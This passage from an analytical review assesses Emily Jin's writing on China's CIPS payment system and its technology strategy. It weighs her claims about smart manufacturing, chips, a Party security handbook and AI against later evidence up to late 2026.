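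The subcommittee's chairman, Jim Himes, asked how to counter China without bringing "economic apocalypse" on the United States, and whether to shut down systems like CIPS and Alipay. Levin and Dueweke favored building something better. Jin didn't speak on that question, but her recommendation to improve dollar payments is consistent with their view. The numbers she gave to support it are poor, because she put cross-border transactions at about $29 trillion "now" and projected $39 trillion by 2022, the year she testified.

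### The record since 2022

CIPS has become much less dependent on SWIFT. According to Steil, it grew from 139 direct participants in 2024 to 193, about two and a half times the June 2022 figure. The renminbi's share of payments over SWIFT has fallen fairly steeply since 2024, while renminbi transactions over CIPS have been rising since 2023. Steil infers from membership and payment totals, not from a count of messages, that large volumes of payment messages have moved from SWIFT to CIPS. Such a shift would explain both trends well.

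In March 2022, Jin told Northrop (2022), a reporter for The Wire China, that a "real messaging system" would be "a pretty clear signal" that China wanted a viable alternative. By that standard, China has now given the signal. If many of the new direct participants are foreign banks, the PBOC has also given up some of the control she expected it to protect.

The renminbi itself has made less progress. Steil cites IMF findings of modest increases in its use for trade, lending abroad and bonds that foreigners issue in China, but the currency still accounts for a tiny percentage of international transactions. China has also not made the reforms that Jin's alternative case depends on. Cheung (2025), in *Beijing Learning Lessons From Russian Response to Financial War*, describes Beijing as pursuing capital controls while speeding up the development of CIPS.

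So far, events fit her base case, including the part about escape valves. She was right that better payment systems wouldn't by themselves make the renminbi a major currency. But CIPS has gained considerable independence without the reforms, and that may be enough for a government worried about sanctions. This independence also makes the monitoring she recommended harder. An analyst who relied on SWIFT's figures after 2024 would have concluded that use of the renminbi was falling, when many of the payments had moved to channels those figures don't cover.

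## China's technology strategy

Jin's work on payments describes a government that wants to rely less on foreign banks and networks, and her work on technology describes the same aim in manufacturing and research. In her fullest account, a 2025 ITIF report with six pages of argument, she argues that China has one plan for technologies it leads in, another for those it lags in and a third for new fields, and that four obstacles could hinder it. Her account of the plans has held up well. The obstacles are real, but so far they have hurt China's economy more than its technology. In all these works, she treats AI as a field of competition between states.

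### Smart manufacturing

Two weeks before she testified to Congress, Jin published *Smart Manufacturing*, an article in Lawfare about China's factories (Jin, 2022). She argued that a country's industrial strength depends on its ordinary factories as well as its most advanced technology. Chinese officials use "smart manufacturing" to mean production that runs on information technology, with data guiding what a factory makes and how its suppliers respond to demand. She wrote that China needed this because its working-age population was shrinking and other countries had cheaper labor.

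Her best evidence concerns robots. In 2020 China had 246 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, about twice the world average, but foreign suppliers provided more than 70 percent of that year's robots. Foreign companies were also investing in Chinese plants and forming joint ventures there. China was therefore relying on foreign firms to build an industry that it hoped would eventually replace them. Jin expected the imports to continue in the short term.

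The German research institute MERICS later described smart manufacturing as a notable success for China. It cited a Chinese industry association's estimate that output would grow from 3 trillion yuan in 2020 to 4.5 trillion in 2024, as well as a 45 percent average rise in efficiency at pilot projects. But pilot projects tend to be showcases, and MERICS also found that factories were struggling to make different devices work together.

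The article contains the most detailed policy advice in Jin's work on technology. She wanted Washington to find out how much American companies were helping China's smart manufacturing, starting with advanced robots that have military uses. She also wanted more security reviews of joint ventures, modeled on a 2020 case in which the US committee that reviews foreign investment ended the exoskeleton maker Ekso Bionics' role in ventures with Chinese partners.

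Within the United States, she recommended long-term investment in industry and workers, more efficient use of energy, and a coordinating role for two offices in the Department of Commerce. She opposed cutting American firms off from China indiscriminately, because competitors from other countries would take the business. She thought firms selling older technology could stay in the Chinese market.

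### The chip association's two statements

In early 2023, Japan and the Netherlands were preparing to join US export controls on chipmaking equipment. The China Semiconductor Industry Association protested on February 15 in a statement in Chinese, followed by a suggested English translation. In *China’s Chip Industry Dismayed by Multilateral Export Controls*, a March 2023 commentary for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Jin compared the two versions and found two omissions and one serious mistranslation.

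The association's English version mistranslates the Chinese. In Chinese, the association warned that tearing apart the global industry would cause "immeasurable harm to the lives and development of people around the world". In English, it warned only that "inappropriate intervention by government and authorities can cause disruption to our industry". Jin concluded that the association was using the Chinese version to rally Chinese companies and the English version to reassure foreigners.

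The omissions are weaker evidence. One omitted claim is that China's chip market "has always maintained open cooperation", which an association trying to reassure foreigners would want to keep. The English version still includes the accusation that the three governments are "destroying" the global semiconductor ecology. Jin acknowledged that the translation might simply be sloppy. In the ITIF report, she uses the same mistranslation as evidence of China's "dual approach" to technology without that caveat.

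In December 2024, the day after Washington announced new controls, the same association and three others rallied Chinese companies more directly, urging them to reconsider buying American chips. *Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions*, from Georgetown's research center CSET, notes that the Party controls all such associations. That supports Jin's reading of a trade group's words as a signal from the state.

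### Commentary on the slowdown

In 2023 and early 2024, Jin often commented on China's economy for Newsweek. CNAS lists several of these stories as "By Emily Jin", including one about the Belt and Road, but Newsweek's reporters wrote them and quoted her.

Her remarks anticipate parts of the ITIF report. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, she doubted that China would respond by creating more entrepreneurial banks. She said in Newsweek's *China Watches U.S. Banking Crisis* that China's financial "machinery is for state-owned enterprises", which was probably one reason some Chinese startups had used Silicon Valley Bank. In May she told Feng (2023), in *China Fears U.S. Debt Default as Much as Anyone*, that Beijing had an interest in protecting the value of its American assets, and she put its holdings of long-term US securities at $1.42 trillion.

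That October, Jin said the slowdown left Chinese policy banks less room to "squander Chinese people's savings" on the Belt and Road. But she told McCartney (2023), in *China's Belt and Road*, that Chinese companies' direct investment in developing countries "remains robust". In January 2024, *Another Sign China's Economy Is in Deep Trouble* (McCartney, 2024) quoted her as saying that the pandemic and the government's strict response had worsened a property slump and weak consumer spending. She added that Xi was moving resources from real estate to strategic industries, and that many people saw this statist approach as an obstacle to growth.

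The property slump has continued. The finance professor Ning Zhu calculated in Semafor's *China's economic challenges* (January 2026) that prices were about 40 percent below their peak and would probably not bottom out that year. The economist Kenneth Rogoff says in Brookings' *A tale of two countries* that the slump "was going to happen anyway" because of demographics and oversupply. This is compatible with Jin's view that the pandemic worsened the problem but did not cause it.

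The stories also help date her career. Newsweek called her a research assistant in May 2023 and a research associate that October, and she was still at CNAS in mid-January 2024. Lawfare's author notes are less useful for this because the site evidently updates them. The note on her 2022 article now gives her Datenna title, and the one on her April 2025 study may be newer than the study.

### The Party text

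Jin's report relies heavily on *The Total National Security Paradigm: A Study Outline*, a Party handbook published in April 2022. The "paradigm" is Xi's doctrine that national security includes the economy, culture and technology as well as military defense. Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025) is Jin's English version of the section on technology, which comes from the seventh chapter. (Her endnotes to the ITIF report mistakenly call it Chapter Six.)

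The translation credits the text to the Office of the Central National Security Commission, and Jin's report adds the Party's Central Propaganda Department as co-author. Jin calls official documents like this one "candid", and the text does contain criticism. But because propagandists helped write it, it shows what leaders want officials to believe, which may differ from what those leaders say in private.

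In the handbook, the Party admits that Chinese research suffers from duplicated funding, scattered teams and unclear roles. It traces the country's dependence on foreign technology to weak basic research. It also names "choke point" areas where China urgently needs technology under its own control:

- oil and gas
- basic raw materials
- high-end chips
- industrial software
- crop seeds
- scientific instruments
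- chemical preparations.

Jin's English version makes China sound weaker than the Chinese text does. She writes that China's innovation capabilities "began at a very weak starting point" and that the efficiency of its innovation system is "low". In the Chinese text, the capacity for original innovation is still not strong and efficiency is still not high. She also writes that China is "beginning to catch up" in some advanced fields, whereas in the Chinese text it is starting to draw level.

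These differences affect the report because its main judgment is that China lags in some fields, is catching up in others and leads in several. The handbook makes slightly stronger claims than the report about the advanced fields. It also describes the weaknesses as faults of the whole innovation system, while Jin limits them to "some domains".

### The three prongs

The first prong of China's strategy, as Jin describes it, is to protect its existing strength in manufacturing. Her main examples are solar panels and electric vehicle batteries. She attributes China's manufacturing strength to a large labor force, dense supplier networks, workers who improve production methods on the factory floor, subsidies and exchange-rate intervention. She notes that Chinese panels and batteries dominate world markets. She also notes that China installed more solar panels in 2023 than the United States had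 in its entire history, but this is weaker evidence of manufacturing strength because it measures how many panels China uses.

The second part of China's strategy is to repair weaknesses, above all in semiconductors. US export controls on the telecoms company ZTE alarmed Chinese policymakers in 2018, and further controls in 2022 and 2023 strengthened their push for self-reliance. Chinese companies rushed to import lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. By Jin's figures, China earmarked $142 billion for semiconductor investment, compared with $39 billion in the United States.

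Jin wrote that it was unclear whether money would be enough for China to replace foreign lithography and design equipment, and that Dutch limits on servicing ASML's machines could hold back China's most advanced chips. She also reported Chinese breakthroughs in lithography and in chips that use light, but noted that nobody had confirmed them.

The strategy seeks self-reliance without isolation. According to the handbook, the more other countries try to block China, the more it needs to stay open. The handbook is stronger evidence for Jin's "dual approach" than the chip association's translation, because in it the Party states this position openly to its own officials.

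The third prong is to lead in new fields such as AI. Jin wrote that the United States had traditionally excelled at breakthroughs such as large language models, while China was strong in data about its population and in applying AI across the economy. Premier Li Qiang called this policy "AI Plus" in 2024. China was publishing more AI research, but the United States had five of the ten most-cited papers on generative AI and China had one.

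The report came out weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which challenged the leading American models. Jin concluded that China "may soon rival other global players". She was rightly cautious about DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.5 million, but she attributed it to the wrong model. Her endnote says the figure was for V3, on which DeepSeek built R1.

### Is data China's advantage?

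The most doubtful part of Jin's account of AI is her claim that China has "unrestricted access to large pools of data from its population". Her only qualification is that the quality of the data also matters and is hard to judge.

The word "unrestricted" contradicts her own work on the e-CNY, which assumes that the state still lacks easy access to much of the payment data that private companies hold.

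Even full access to a population's data helps some kinds of AI much more than others. Payment records are useful for detecting fraud, and camera footage for recognizing faces. Neither does much to teach a language model to write software or prove theorems, and competition has been fiercest in language models.

Data also has little value until companies use it. *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, an essay featured by the Foreign Policy Research Institute's Technology Initiative, argues that assessments of technological leadership give too little weight to how well a country spreads new technology through its economy. Jin is right that Beijing promotes diffusion, but the essay's title implies that the results have been disappointing.

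Consumer technology may be an exception. Shen and Ao's *China's tech giants set to lead AI growth in 2026* cites JPMorgan analysts who expected people in China to keep adopting AI features but saw no "clear evidence" yet that companies were making money from them. Access to data probably helps China with particular applications, but Jin gives too little evidence to call it the country's main advantage.

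### The four obstacles

Jin argues that China has excellent elite universities but has neglected the broader workforce. In 2021 its government spent 3.3 percent of GDP on education, compared with 4.3 percent in the United States. She says this gap is larger than it looks because China had 740.4 million workers in 2023 and the United States had 134.1 million.

According to her endnotes, the Chinese figure covers all employed people, while the American one covers only full-time employees. Including part-time workers would lower her ratio of 5.5 to one, though China would still have several times as many workers. Spending per student would also have been a better test, since most education spending goes to people who haven't started work.

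Jin is persuasive on the *hukou*, the household registration system that limits where people can live and work and so keeps many from good schools and jobs. She also cites youth unemployment of 17 percent in October 2024, but this is less persuasive because she attributes much of it to a shortage of jobs for graduates, which suggests that the economy can't use the educated people it already has. China's university enrollment rose from 2 million in 1990 to 44 million in 2021.

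State-owned companies receive a disproportionate share of credit even though they are often less efficient than private ones. Jin's notes cite IMF research that put their productivity 30 percent below that of private firms in the same sector, and a later estimate of about 20 percent. She wants more capital to go to private companies, but considers this second best to raising household incomes so that people spend more, a reform she sees as politically harder.

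Beijing can mobilize resources quickly, but local officials often hand them to favored companies. Jin cites a 2022 study of listed Chinese manufacturers that found little evidence that rising subsidies had made them more productive. She was unsure whether concentrating decisions in Party bodies, as Xi has done, would help. The research organization RAND has since suggested that it might not, because centralization could suppress the local experiments behind China's earlier gains.

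Foreign export controls cut China off from technology it still needs, especially in semiconductors. Jin points out that resistance had spread beyond Washington by January 2025, when Japan expanded its chip controls and the European Union found that China unfairly restricted purchases of European medical devices. But she also says that such pressure makes Beijing work harder at self-reliance, so the restrictions may slow China now and strengthen it later.

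Jin writes that each of the four could "severely undermine" China's technology security. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and supplied her education figures, has since taken a different view of industrial policy. In *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), it writes that planning, massive state funding and a willingness to adapt have allowed China to "overcome previous industrial policy failures".

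Other recent work suggests that both are partly right. RAND found impressive gains in technology, manufacturing scale and supply chains, but also weak demand and low productivity that industrial policy doesn't fix. *Industrial policy and technology linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) similarly describes competitive high-tech industries alongside depressed demand, destructive competition between local governments and resistance from trading partners. Jin relies on two of Schindowski's earlier papers, so this one isn't a fully independent check on her work, but RAND reached much the same conclusion.

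Most of Jin's evidence on credit and bureaucracy is about productivity and growth. It shows that China is sacrificing a lot of both for its technology, but not that the strategy will fail, since a country can waste a great deal of money and still build a world-class battery industry. Jin also argues that Xi is prepared to accept years of poor economic performance in return for long-term strength. If so, a weak economy alone is unlikely to make him change course.

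### AI and chips in late 2026

Jin's prediction that China would be a serious rival in AI has largely come true. In February 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese models were closer to their American rivals than ever. As of December, the strongest public models are still American, while the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind.

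Her caution about chips also looks right. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), published in May, still treats China's manufacturing processes as a limitation. It considers whether the chipmaker SMIC could compensate by doubling its output, and whether Huawei could do so with advanced packaging, which combines several pieces of silicon in one chip. In August, Terzer's *China's semiconductor landscape* (2026), written for the consultancy Sinolytics, described a fragmented industry that was progressing unevenly, and considered self-sufficiency too broad a question to be useful.

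Jin had suggested that China's only option might be to innovate around the controls. Packaging is an attempt to do that without matching the best foreign machines. The shortage also seems to have hurt AI less than one might expect from her emphasis on chips, since JPMorgan's analysts thought it unlikely to be a significant short-term obstacle for China's internet companies.

### Advice to Washington

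Jin's *A Policymaker's Guide* contains very little advice for policymakers. Apart from a call to assess China clearly, its only advice is a sentence at the end recommending more public spending on fields like engineering and science, and "appropriate" policies on trade, tax and regulation. Few people would disagree with this, because she doesn't say which policies would be appropriate.

The most important of those choices is whether to tighten export controls. Jin's evidence suggests that controls have held back Chinese chipmaking and also given Beijing a stronger reason to build its own industry. She doesn't say which effect matters more, or how Washington should weigh them. Her 2022 article is still the better guide to what she would have the government do, because it named agencies, gave a test for which technologies to restrict and explained why some American firms should stay in China.

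In Kellogg Insight's *4 Trends to Watch in China's Economy*, from February 2026, the economist Nancy Qian said that the United States was cutting research funding and limiting immigration while China spent heavily on research and announced new visas for skilled workers. If those visas attract scientists who would otherwise have gone to the United States, they will help China with the shortage of top talent that Jin counts among its main weaknesses.
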